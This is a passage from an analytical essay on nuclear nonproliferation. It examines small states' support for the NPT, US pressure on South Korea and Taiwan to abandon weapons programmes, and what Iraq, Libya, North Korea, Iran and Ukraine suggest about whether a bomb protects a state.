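China's early position was closer to the great-power argument. After its first test in 1964, the Chinese government said it had built the bomb to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, and called for a world summit to ban nuclear weapons completely. In 1963, it had argued that nuclear weapons endangered peace in the hands of imperialist countries but helped peace in the hands of socialist ones. In 1968, it denounced the NPT as a fraud by the two superpowers.

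Neither China nor India represents small states. Both were able to build the bomb, and both became less interested in equality once they had it. China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of its five privileged members. India has never joined but opposes the further spread of nuclear weapons.

### The ban treaty and the 2026 Review Conference

Non-nuclear states eventually tried to remove the inequality without the nuclear powers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, but in July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Its members scheduled their first review conference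 for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York.

Meanwhile the NPT's own review conferences have stalled. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each failed over a single regional issue, which this May was Iran. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, blamed Israeli and American actions in an interview with Chernenko (2026) for the newspaper *Kommersant*, though Russia has its own reasons to blame Washington. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and civilian nuclear technology.

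These failures do not mean that non-nuclear states have stopped supporting nonproliferation. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) describes it as a principle that still unites all but a few countries. The conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a document that nearly all the others would accept. An agreed text would not have proved much either, since the members agreed on several before 2015 without settling their differences over disarmament.

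### A real gain or a lack of choice?

Small states may support nonproliferation because it makes them safer, or because they gave in to pressure or had no better option. Their membership of the NPT is consistent with either explanation. Once a treaty exists, a state that stays out faces suspicion and may lose trade in nuclear technology, so joining can be sensible even for a government that wishes the treaty had never been written. Requests for a ban that does not yet exist, or that great powers oppose, are better evidence of what small states want.

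Ireland's campaign passes this test because it began against American resistance. The ban treaty passes it more clearly. It was written against American wishes, and in 2020 the United States urged states that had joined to withdraw. If these states had accepted nonproliferation only under American pressure, they could have dropped it in this treaty. Instead, each member again promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in the preamble they call the NPT a "cornerstone".

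None of this shows that the gain is large. Most of these governments gave up little, so even a small benefit would have been reason enough to agree. The countries that would have given up more, such as India and Brazil, were much harder to persuade. Even so, small states may have gained a lot.

What non-nuclear states failed to get is just as informative.

| What they asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
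| No transfers of nuclear weapons (Ireland, 1958) | A binding rule in the NPT |
| A way for states to refuse to host nuclear weapons (Sweden, 1961) | No rule in the NPT, but a ban on hosting in Latin America and in the 2017 treaty |
| No nuclear attacks on members of the zone (Latin America, 1967) | Promises from all five nuclear-weapon states by 1979 |
| Disarmament (the NPT in 1968 and its extension in 1995) | A duty to negotiate, with no deadline |
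| A complete ban (2017) | A treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Small states did best when the superpowers came to want the same thing, and worst when a request would have required the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons. They helped put nonproliferation on the agenda, but the great powers decided how much of it became law. This supports the claim that the NPT suits great powers especially well, though small states may still have been right to want the part they got.

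Most critics of the nuclear hierarchy also oppose new nuclear states. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Ireland and six other states sponsored a resolution that The Irish Times described in *Irish call for abolition of nuclear arms wins decisive UN support*. The resolution called on the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, and on states that had shown they could build the bomb to renounce it. The sponsors wanted states to be equal because none had nuclear weapons. A tenth nuclear state would make the world slightly more equal, but it would also add a government that had to agree to disarm and that might start a nuclear war.

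A small state can therefore believe that great powers gain more from the NPT and still have good reason to support it, since the alternative is usually a world with more nuclear states, not a fairer treaty. This reasoning is least persuasive to a government that expects a great power to invade, because the treaty does little to prevent an invasion.

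## American policy towards allies that wanted the bomb

South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 while its president was secretly trying to build a bomb. The United States stopped him, though it had no wish to invade South Korea and kept about 40,000 troops there to defend it. If American leaders had feared only hostile arsenals, they should have let such a close ally go ahead. Their opposition makes more sense if they also feared losing influence and freedom of action.

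### Force or friendship

In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), Kroenig tested his own power-projection theory against what he calls political relationship theory, the simpler idea that states mainly oppose their enemies getting the bomb. The theories' predictions differ for two kinds of country.

| Country that wants the bomb | Political relationship theory | Power-projection theory |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy the great power could invade | Oppose | Oppose |
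| Friend the great power could invade | Tolerate | Oppose |
| Enemy the great power could not invade | Oppose | Tolerate or help |
| Friend the great power could not invade | Tolerate | Tolerate or help |

Kroenig compared the theories with the great powers' nonproliferation policies from 1945 to 2000. Both found some support, but power-projection theory did significantly better.

This is good evidence that governments object to their friends' bombs as well as their enemies', but weaker evidence for Kroenig's explanation. The United States could send an army almost anywhere for most of this period, so his theory predicts that it would oppose nearly every new arsenal and cannot explain why it pressed some friends much harder than others. States with powerful armies also tend to have other advantages. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, agree with Kroenig that other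 countries' bombs constrain the strongest states most, but add that American power made other governments easier to sway and that the strongest states are the most willing to provide things that benefit everyone. Any of these could produce the pattern Kroenig found.

The evidence for each theory also depends heavily on how one classifies the cases. Washington pressed Israel about its nuclear reactor for most of the 1960s and then stopped, so American policy towards Israel supports power-projection theory in 1963 but political relationship theory in 1970.

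In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that nonproliferation has been central to American strategy, and that the United States restrained "friend and foe alike" with tools ranging from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. He thinks it had two aims, to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action. An ally's bomb could endanger both, since the ally might start a nuclear war that reached American cities. American opposition to allies' arsenals therefore doesn't show which aim mattered more, and the Gilpatric report of 1965 doesn't settle the question either.

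### South Korea's reprocessing plant

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, lost confidence in American protection in 1970, when President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in the country. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes the secret weapons project that Park then launched. The project needed a reprocessing plant to obtain plutonium. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reports that South Korea approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, but American opposition ended those efforts. South Korea then turned to France and signed a contract with a French company in April 1975.

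Park told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. In June 1975 he told American columnists that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost America's "nuclear umbrella", the promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. Officially, the French plant was for research. When South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make material for weapons, the American deputy secretary of state replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted that this point was "devastating".

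The main American threat to South Korea concerned nuclear power. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord 1975), a secret memorandum by two senior State Department officials, urged Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to warn Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American credits for a power reactor unless it cancelled a French reprocessing plant. The memorandum ruled out threats to the security relationship, but it recommended telling Seoul that cancelling the plant was of key importance to relations as a whole. Washington offered to support a reprocessing plant that several countries in the region would share. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also insisted that Seoul give up the French plant.

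South Korean officials asked why Japan could buy a much larger plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the strip of land that divides the two Koreas, and that Washington had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react. According to the Korea Times (2008), he also cited the balance of power on the peninsula and Japan's opposition. Lodal and Elliott predicted in another memorandum to Kissinger, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, that North Korea would press its allies for a similar capability.

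In South Korea's case, American officials worried about a chain reaction in the region and about a war that their own troops would have to fight. Habib and Lord also feared that Seoul wanted a "security option independent of the US" and that acquiescing would make it harder for Washington to arrange a stable peace in Korea. These worries match two of the costs on Kroenig's list, being drawn into crises and losing influence over allies. None of them involved an option to use force against South Korea, so his test of whether a great power could invade the country seems to have had little to do with the decision. The test also doesn't explain why Washington treated Japan and South Korea differently, since American forces could have fought in either country as easily.

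South Korea refused to cancel the plant in September and October 1975, then gave in the following January. Choi and Lee attribute the reversal partly to a separate negotiation between Washington and Paris. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American help with France's nuclear missiles, and he delayed approval of the Korean plant while the two governments discussed that help. The United States was thus helping one ally improve its arsenal while stopping another from building one. The French arsenal already existed, and by the early 1970s Washington saw it as a useful counterweight to Soviet forces in Europe.

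In return for giving up the plant, South Korea kept its access to American and Canadian reactors and began talks on further American nuclear help. Choi and Lee write that many historians also stress President Ford's assurance that he would not withdraw American troops or nuclear weapons from the country. Some think Park was always willing to end the programme in exchange for concessions, and Choi and Lee argue that he used the French contract to get as many as he could.

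Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had dealt South Korea's programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Lodal and Elliott had warned that Park would still have reasons to want a bomb if he lost the plant, because the United States could not give him the long-term guarantee he wanted. Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976, but the next American president, Jimmy Carter, planned to withdraw all American ground troops. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* uses a declassified CIA report to show that some nuclear activity continued, partly in response to Carter's plan, which he eventually dropped. Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) finds that South Korea went on violating international safeguards into the early 1980s.

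### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan had an even stronger reason to want the bomb. China claimed the island and had been a nuclear power since 1964, and the United States, Taiwan's protector, was now seeking better relations with China. An American assessment quoted by the Taipei Times (2007) concluded that Taiwan might see nuclear weapons as "one of the few feasible deterrents to communist attack".

In 1973 the State Department learned that Taiwan had approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant, and it sent a team to warn that such a plant would damage cooperation with the United States. In 1976 the American ambassador raised the matter with Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, and the government promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing. American suspicions continued. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes further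 inspections in 1977, and the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains instructions for another protest to Chiang, who was by then president. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) considers even these approaches to Taiwan's leader only partly successful. Washington had to intervene again in the late 1980s.

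Taiwan got much less in return than South Korea. It kept American cooperation on nuclear power, but in January 1979, a few months after the protest to Chiang, the United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing. A year later it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Washington continued to sell the island weapons, but Taiwan had now lost both a possible deterrent and the formal guarantee that was supposed to make one unnecessary.

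Lanoszka suggests that American nonproliferation policy may have been partly a by-product of other aims. He points out that ending South Korea's programme helped keep the peninsula stable while Washington improved its relations with China. That motive was probably stronger in Taiwan's case, since a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked those relations. It would also explain why American officials kept so quiet about both programmes. The United States was protecting its mainly diplomatic interests as a great power.

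### Why Washington accepted Israel's arsenal

Israel got the bomb with French help and kept American support. In September 1969 President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. American inspections of the Dimona reactor also ended.

Anderson and colleagues count the deals that kept the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan secret as successes of American policy. That is generous in Israel's case, since Washington had spent most of the 1960s trying to prevent the arsenal altogether. Secrecy still had some value to the United States, because an undeclared Israeli bomb put less pressure on Arab governments to build their own or to ask Moscow for one.

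The understanding with Israel is hard for power-projection theory to explain, because American forces could reach Israel throughout. Kroenig could reply that the United States opposed the Israeli bomb until it existed, and that accepting a bomb it had failed to prevent is different from approving of it. The bomb also took away no freedom of action that Washington wanted, since no president was planning to invade Israel. But this cannot explain why Washington treated South Korea and Taiwan differently, because no president was planning to invade them either.

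Timing and leverage better explain why the United States treated Israel and South Korea differently. Israel had assembled a weapon by 1969, had no American garrison or defence treaty to lose, and did not depend on American reactors for electricity. South Korea in 1975 had no plutonium and needed American loans, which made it, as Lanoszka puts it, "an easy target".

The Cold War probably mattered too. The Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies*, about a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, compares American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Taliaferro argues that the ultimate goal of every administration from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush was to contain Soviet influence. If so, we would expect Washington to oppose an ally's bomb when it might help Moscow, but tolerate it when a quarrel with the ally would help Moscow more.

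### The benefits of an armed ally

An ally with its own bomb could help the United States in some ways. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025) notes that extended deterrence strains credibility, because an enemy may doubt that Washington would start a nuclear war on another country's behalf. An ally's threat to use nuclear weapons in its own defence is easier to believe.

Suppose an attacker sees a 5% chance that the United States would answer an invasion of its ally with nuclear strikes that do 1,000 units of damage. The attacker's expected loss is 50 units. A small arsenal of the ally's own might do only 200 units of damage, but if the attacker sees a 50% chance of its use, the expected loss is 100 units. These figures are invented, and they assume that the ally's weapons would survive a first attack, but they show how a much smaller arsenal can be the better deterrent. If the ally had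 such an arsenal, the United States might be able to bring some troops home, and an American president would be less likely to face the choice de Gaulle described between New York and Paris.

Keeping an ally from building a bomb also takes money and effort, and may require troops, a believable promise of protection and repeated concessions. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised South Korea more consultation on nuclear matters and a more visible presence of American strategic forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues read this as a sign that Washington now has to "pay more" for the same promise.

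Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from the case of West Germany that protecting an ally may not be enough to stop it from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also need to threaten to abandon it. Lanoszka finds this puzzling, because allies often want the bomb out of fear of abandonment. The threat could still work if the ally believes that it will keep its protection by complying and lose it by refusing. But a government that expects the Americans to leave anyway has no reason to comply. Lanoszka therefore thinks economic and technological pressure works better, and Washington relied mainly on such pressure in South Korea.

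American guarantees did not remove all interest in the bomb. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had done so by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. American allies tended to be richer and freer to make their own choices, so the comparison doesn't show that the guarantees failed. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work best as a threat. Governments that fear them never start a weapons programme, so the cases we can see are mostly those in which the threat had already failed. Lanoszka doubts that other governments learned to fear sanctions from the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, because Washington pressured both in secret.

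American governments presumably would not have gone to this trouble if they had thought friendly arsenals were a net benefit.

### Poland, South Korea and "America First"

The question came up again in 2025, when President Trump said that allies could no longer count on the United States as the final guarantor of their security. In March, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, suggested that his country might need nuclear weapons. Both of South Korea's main parties were discussing the same idea. Defense One (2025) predicted that the first wave of new nuclear states would include important American allies.

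In *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt ‘America First’*, Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025) tried to persuade the administration to care about proliferation. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi had worked on nuclear policy under President Biden. The three argue that the United States originally opposed proliferation out of self-interest rather than idealism, because it "dilutes the privileges of power" whether the new nuclear state is a friend or an enemy. A nuclear-armed ally would be more likely to act independently in politics and trade. It might also provoke a stronger enemy and force Washington to intervene. If South Korea built a bomb, they expect that Japan, Taiwan, Poland and Saudi Arabia might follow.

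This states the great-power argument very plainly, and it comes from people who had helped run the policy. They were writing for an administration that distrusts alliances, so they had good reason to stress American power over the interests of other countries. But they present American power as the policy's historical motive as well as a useful argument for it.

The examples of nuclear-armed friends drawing Washington into crises vary in strength. The best is probably Israel in the 1973 war. Another is the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved Britain, France and Israel, but only Britain had the bomb then. Suez is better evidence against the argument, since the United States forced Britain to withdraw by putting pressure on the pound, and Britain's nuclear weapons did nothing to prevent it.

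Panda and colleagues concede that armed allies could save the United States a lot of money on troops abroad and keep it out of some distant crises. Whether an ally's bomb would draw America into more wars or fewer depends largely on whether Washington would keep protecting the ally. If it continued, it would share the risks of decisions it no longer controlled. If it withdrew, it would be less likely to be dragged into a war but would lose most of its influence over the ally.

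A February 2026 article in Breaking Defense says it is optimistic to think, as some do, that more nuclear-armed friends would help check China and Russia. It says American guarantees were meant to keep the spread of nuclear weapons from pulling the United States into major wars. This is again a concern about being drawn into wars, rather than about keeping the ability to start them.

Kroenig's theory suggests that American policy might also soften as the reach of American forces shrinks. Anderson and colleagues report that, on a common index of the resources needed for conventional war, the American share of world power fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. They expect this decline to make American nonproliferation policy less effective, and they think power partly motivates the United States to prevent proliferation. A president who plans to defend fewer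 countries may care less whether the others get the bomb.

### What the allies gained

Panda and colleagues argue that restraint was good for the allies too, because they avoided the expense of a nuclear programme and could build wealth instead. They also avoided the dangerous period before a first bomb is ready. Russia, China or North Korea would have a strong incentive to attack an unfinished programme, and its plants would be hard to protect.

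After South Korea gave up seeking the bomb, it kept its American garrison, grew rich and became a major exporter of nuclear technology. It may well have gained more from the bargain than the United States did, because its survival was at stake, while the United States was mainly protecting its influence and avoiding the risk of a distant war.

Much of South Korea's gain came from its alliance with the United States rather than from staying non-nuclear. Britain and France had both American protection and their own bombs. If the United States would have kept defending a nuclear-armed South Korea, Park Chung-hee gave up a weapon for protection he could have had anyway. If it would have left, as he had reason to fear, he probably made a good trade. Park could not know which was true, and the United States had good reason to keep him uncertain.

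The ally also took a different risk from the United States, which got what it wanted as soon as the ally stopped, while the ally got a promise that later presidents could break. Taiwan lost its defence treaty within four years of promising to give up reprocessing, and Carter planned to withdraw troops from South Korea soon after Park had cancelled the French plant. Panda's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) finds allies again less certain of American protection, and CSIS's *Why Trump’s Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* warns that some may restart work on the bomb. South Korea would have to do so within range of North Korea, which now has the bomb.

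## Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine

For most of the Cold War the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. In *Three Propositions for a New Era Nuclear Policy*, Aspin (1992) told that year's graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the United States no longer benefited from nuclear weapons in this way. They still made weak states the equal of strong ones, but the United States was now "not the equalizer but the equalizee". Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and became defence secretary the following January, imagined a magic wand that could wipe out every nuclear weapon and the knowledge of how to build one. He said Washington would have refused to wave it during the Cold War, because conventional war would then have favoured Moscow, but would have done so "in a nanosecond" once the Soviet Union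 had collapsed.

Aspin, who was about to run the Pentagon, was making the great-power argument, but he also had a simpler fear. He told the graduates that they were much less likely than his generation had been to see many nuclear explosions, but perhaps more likely to see one.

### Half a dozen Iraqi bombs

Aspin asked his audience to suppose that Saddam Hussein had owned half a dozen usable nuclear weapons before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq could not have reached the United States, but it might have been able to hit Tel Aviv, Riyadh or Ankara. Aspin considered whether the United States would still have driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 and said, "The outcome may have been the same but I am not sure."

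All three cities on Aspin's list belong to other countries. *The Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Armed Iran*, a study from around 2010 that the Pentagon later released, explains why that would matter to Washington. A nuclear-armed opponent could threaten the air bases, ports and assembly areas that American forces use, and the cities of any country that hosts them. Some allies might then refuse access. Even if they agreed, American commanders might have to keep their forces spread out to make them harder to target. In 1990 the United States spent months massing troops in Saudi Arabia, within range of Iraqi missiles, so a few Iraqi nuclear weapons could have ruined the plan before the fighting began.

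In *U.S. Security Policy in a Nuclear-Armed World*, the MIT political scientist Barry Posen (2000) analysed the same counterfactual, examining how an Iraqi bomb might have changed American incentives to confront the invasion. According to Greene (2001), in *The Coming Crisis*, a review of the book that contains the chapter, Posen concluded that even against a nuclear-armed Iraq, Washington "should not and probably would not hesitate to intervene" where its vital interests were at stake. Utgoff (2000), the book's editor, went further in *The Coming Crisis*, concluding that Washington seemed more likely to act against a regional aggressor with nuclear weapons than against one without them.

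There is a sensible argument for Utgoff's conclusion, though it sounds perverse. If six bombs had let Iraq keep Kuwait, any government that wanted a neighbour's land would have had a strong reason to build its own. American promises to small states would also have lost much of their value. An Iraqi arsenal would therefore have made both fighting and not fighting worse options for the United States, and it isn't obvious which would have worsened more.

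The deterrent value of an Iraqi bomb would have depended largely on the kind of war. Saddam would have had little reason to use it in a war over Kuwait if he expected to remain in power afterwards, and much more if an American army was approaching Baghdad. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) made a similar distinction about Iran. An Iranian bomb would "take unprovoked regime change off the table", but threats to use it for lesser aims would be far less credible. On this view, the 1991 war, which stopped once Kuwait was free, might have gone ahead against a nuclear-armed Iraq, but the 2003 invasion almost certainly would not have. Deterring that invasion would have limited American freedom of action, but whether it would have harmed the United States is debatable.

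Posen and Utgoff published these judgments when American power was near its peak, and Posen limited his to cases involving vital interests. Their predictions are careful but untested, because no president has yet had to decide whether to expel a small nuclear power from a country it has seized.

### Five records

Aspin's question is hypothetical, so people usually argue about it by comparing what happened to real countries.

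| Country | Nuclear weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Sought a bomb in the 1980s; inspectors dismantled the programme after 1991 | Israel bombed its reactor in 1981; the United States invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | Gave up its programme in December 2003 | NATO bombed it in 2011 and the government fell |
| North Korea | Tested its first bomb in 2006 | No invasion |
| Iran | Enriched uranium close to weapons grade but built no known bomb | Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 and again from February 2026 |
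| Ukraine | Sent the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia by 1996 | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |

North Korea is the only one of the five countries to have built its own nuclear weapons, and the only one that no great power has attacked in the past seventy years.

Libya is the most cited example. Muammar Gaddafi's government bought centrifuges and a weapon design from A. Q. Khan's network, then handed the equipment over in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. Seven years later an uprising broke out. The United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed the government's army, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011.

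In 2003 Iraq had no nuclear weapon to deter an invasion and no working programme to build one, but American leaders said that it was trying to get one, and this was among their main reasons for invading.

### Iran's two wars

Iran's record has changed the most. Israel began bombing the country on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next morning, but they have never seen it.

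On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, while the American navy blockaded Iran. In June they agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently.

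A week later the head of the IAEA said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But fighting resumed on 8 July, and the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) described how the fighting was undermining the June promises. In September inspectors got into only the Bushehr power station. That month, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations.

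Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* summarises the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Before the first war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further to about 90%. The agency believes a significant part of it is in tunnels at Isfahan but has not been able to check.

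On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Washington and Tehran were also holding quiet talks, and President Trump had said earlier that month that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

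Iran's lack of a bomb left the United States and Israel free to attack it, and they did so twice, as the great-power argument would lead us to expect. But the wars also raise doubts about how much the two countries gained from that freedom. Iran made the second war costly without a nuclear weapon by closing the Strait of Hormuz. And after two bombing campaigns, nobody outside Iran can account for the nuclear material that worried its enemies most.

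The wars also bear on Kroenig's test of a powerful state, which is whether it can fight a ground war in the target country. NATO fought in Libya from the air, and the attacks on Iran also began as air strikes, with Israel taking a leading part. Chappell's objection to this test now looks stronger than it did in 2021, because Israel could not conquer Iran but had a great deal of freedom of action that a nuclear-armed Iran could take away.

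### What Pyongyang, Tehran and Kyiv say they learned

In March 2011, days after the attack on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had used talk of security guarantees and better relations to disarm Libya, and had then attacked it. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, replied that it was absurd to compare his country, which had nuclear weapons, with one that had barely begun to develop them. Kim Jong Un told North Korea's parliament in September 2025 that the world knew what the United States did to countries once they had disarmed.

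These statements cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb, since it had tested two before NATO bombed Libya. They are better evidence of why it will not give up its weapons. They are also convenient for a government that has other reasons to keep its arsenal, such as prestige and the army's support. Still, North Korea seems to have planned for the kind of attack that other governments suffered. A 2022 law calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. A campaign like the one that killed Khamenei would meet that condition.

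Iranian leaders have been more guarded. In March 2011 Khamenei mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West, and said Iran had done the opposite. Yet in 2015 his government accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, so he cannot have thought every concession led to ruin. President Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018. In 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said Iran would have to change its military doctrine if its existence came under threat.

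Iran still officially denies wanting a bomb, and its public complaint in November 2026 was about inspections. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Reza Najafi, the Iranian ambassador to the IAEA, as saying that holding Iran responsible for the breakdown in monitoring would mean blaming the victim. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so this is the position Tehran wants foreigners to hear. If Khamenei's successors have privately decided that they need a bomb, they have good reason to keep that secret until they have one.

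Ukrainian leaders talk mostly about broken promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, signed in connection with Ukraine's joining the NPT, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Five days before the full-scale invasion of 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Munich that his country had neither nuclear weapons nor security. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum a monument to short-sightedness.

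That October, Zelensky had said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance. He soon clarified that he wanted NATO membership and that Ukraine was not building a bomb. So he drew the lesson that a state which gives up nuclear weapons needs a protector with a real obligation to fight for it. An ally such as South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil, could accept that lesson and remain non-nuclear.

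### North Korea's guns

North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea long before its first nuclear test in 2006. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within reach of the North's long-range artillery. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor that produced North Korea's plutonium, but it chose to negotiate, largely because a strike might have started a war that would devastate Seoul.

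*The Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Armed Iran* argues that North Korea's large army, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and artillery had already deterred an American or South Korean attack, and that nuclear weapons had added little leverage. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China.

The lack of an invasion since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 is very weak evidence that the bomb prevented one. Nobody invaded in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and that test either. If the yearly chance of an invasion without the bomb had been 1%, a non-nuclear North Korea would still have had about an 82% chance of avoiding invasion for the next twenty years.

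But when the Pentagon's study was written, North Korea had tested two fairly small weapons. In 2017 it tested a far more powerful one, along with missiles that can probably reach American cities. Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" that summer and later met Kim Jong Un for talks. North Korea may not have needed a bomb to deter a conventional invasion, but Washington must now consider a direct risk to the United States in any crisis on the peninsula.

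The study also describes a selection effect. The governments most likely to fight the United States have the strongest reason to want nuclear weapons. A simple comparison of countries with and without the bomb could therefore understate the protection it provides, because the countries that seek it were already in more danger.

### The years before the bomb is ready

The selection effect can't explain everything, since some countries were attacked because of their nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the June 2025 strikes largely targeted Iran's enrichment plants. Aspin expected more such attacks, and told the 1992 graduates that they might have to choose between using force against a country like Iraq and welcoming "a dangerous new member to the nuclear club".

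A government that concludes from Libya's experience that it needs a bomb has to survive the time it takes to build one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state with no nuclear programme faces a 2% chance of attack each year. A ten-year programme raises this to 5% while it lasts, and a finished arsenal then lowers it to 0.5%. Over thirty years, the state has about a 45% chance of being attacked at least once if it never tries to build the bomb, and about a 46% chance if it builds one. The totals are close because so much of the danger falls in the first ten years. A state that can hide its programme, or finish it quickly, would do much better.

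On these assumptions, the worst choice is to spend years seeking a bomb without finishing one, which is close to what Iran did. Its attackers would probably have been more cautious if Iran had already built a few nuclear weapons, and they would have had much less reason to attack if it had enriched no uranium. Iran's record makes both claims plausible, so an Iranian official can reasonably conclude that Iran should have built the bomb, and an official in another country can conclude that it is safer never to start.

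When Gaddafi agreed to disarm in 2003, Libya gave up a chance of building a bomb rather than a deterrent it already had. It had never made weapons-grade uranium, and much of its equipment was still in crates. To have a bomb by 2011, it would have had to complete a difficult programme that American and British intelligence had already uncovered.

A finished bomb might have kept NATO out of Libya, though it would not have prevented the uprising against Gaddafi, and he could hardly have used it on Libyan cities that he hoped to recapture. NATO governments were acting to protect Libyan civilians, and few of their voters would have accepted even a small risk to Rome or Paris to do so. A small arsenal probably deters humanitarian interventions more easily than other kinds, because the intervening state usually has the least at stake in them.

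### Whose weapons were in Ukraine?

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had close to 2,000 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, more than Britain, France and China combined. But Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles. Ukraine had skilled engineers and a large missile factory, and in time it might have gained control of the weapons or built new ones. It would have had to do this during an economic collapse and against the wishes of Russia and the United States, and Russia could have attacked before Ukraine succeeded.

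Ukraine gave up the materials for a possible deterrent, rather than the deterrent it is usually described as giving up before Russia invaded. Those materials were still worth something. If Ukraine had somehow come through those years with even a few weapons of its own, Russia would have had to think much harder before invading in 2014 and 2022, but nobody can say how likely that outcome was.

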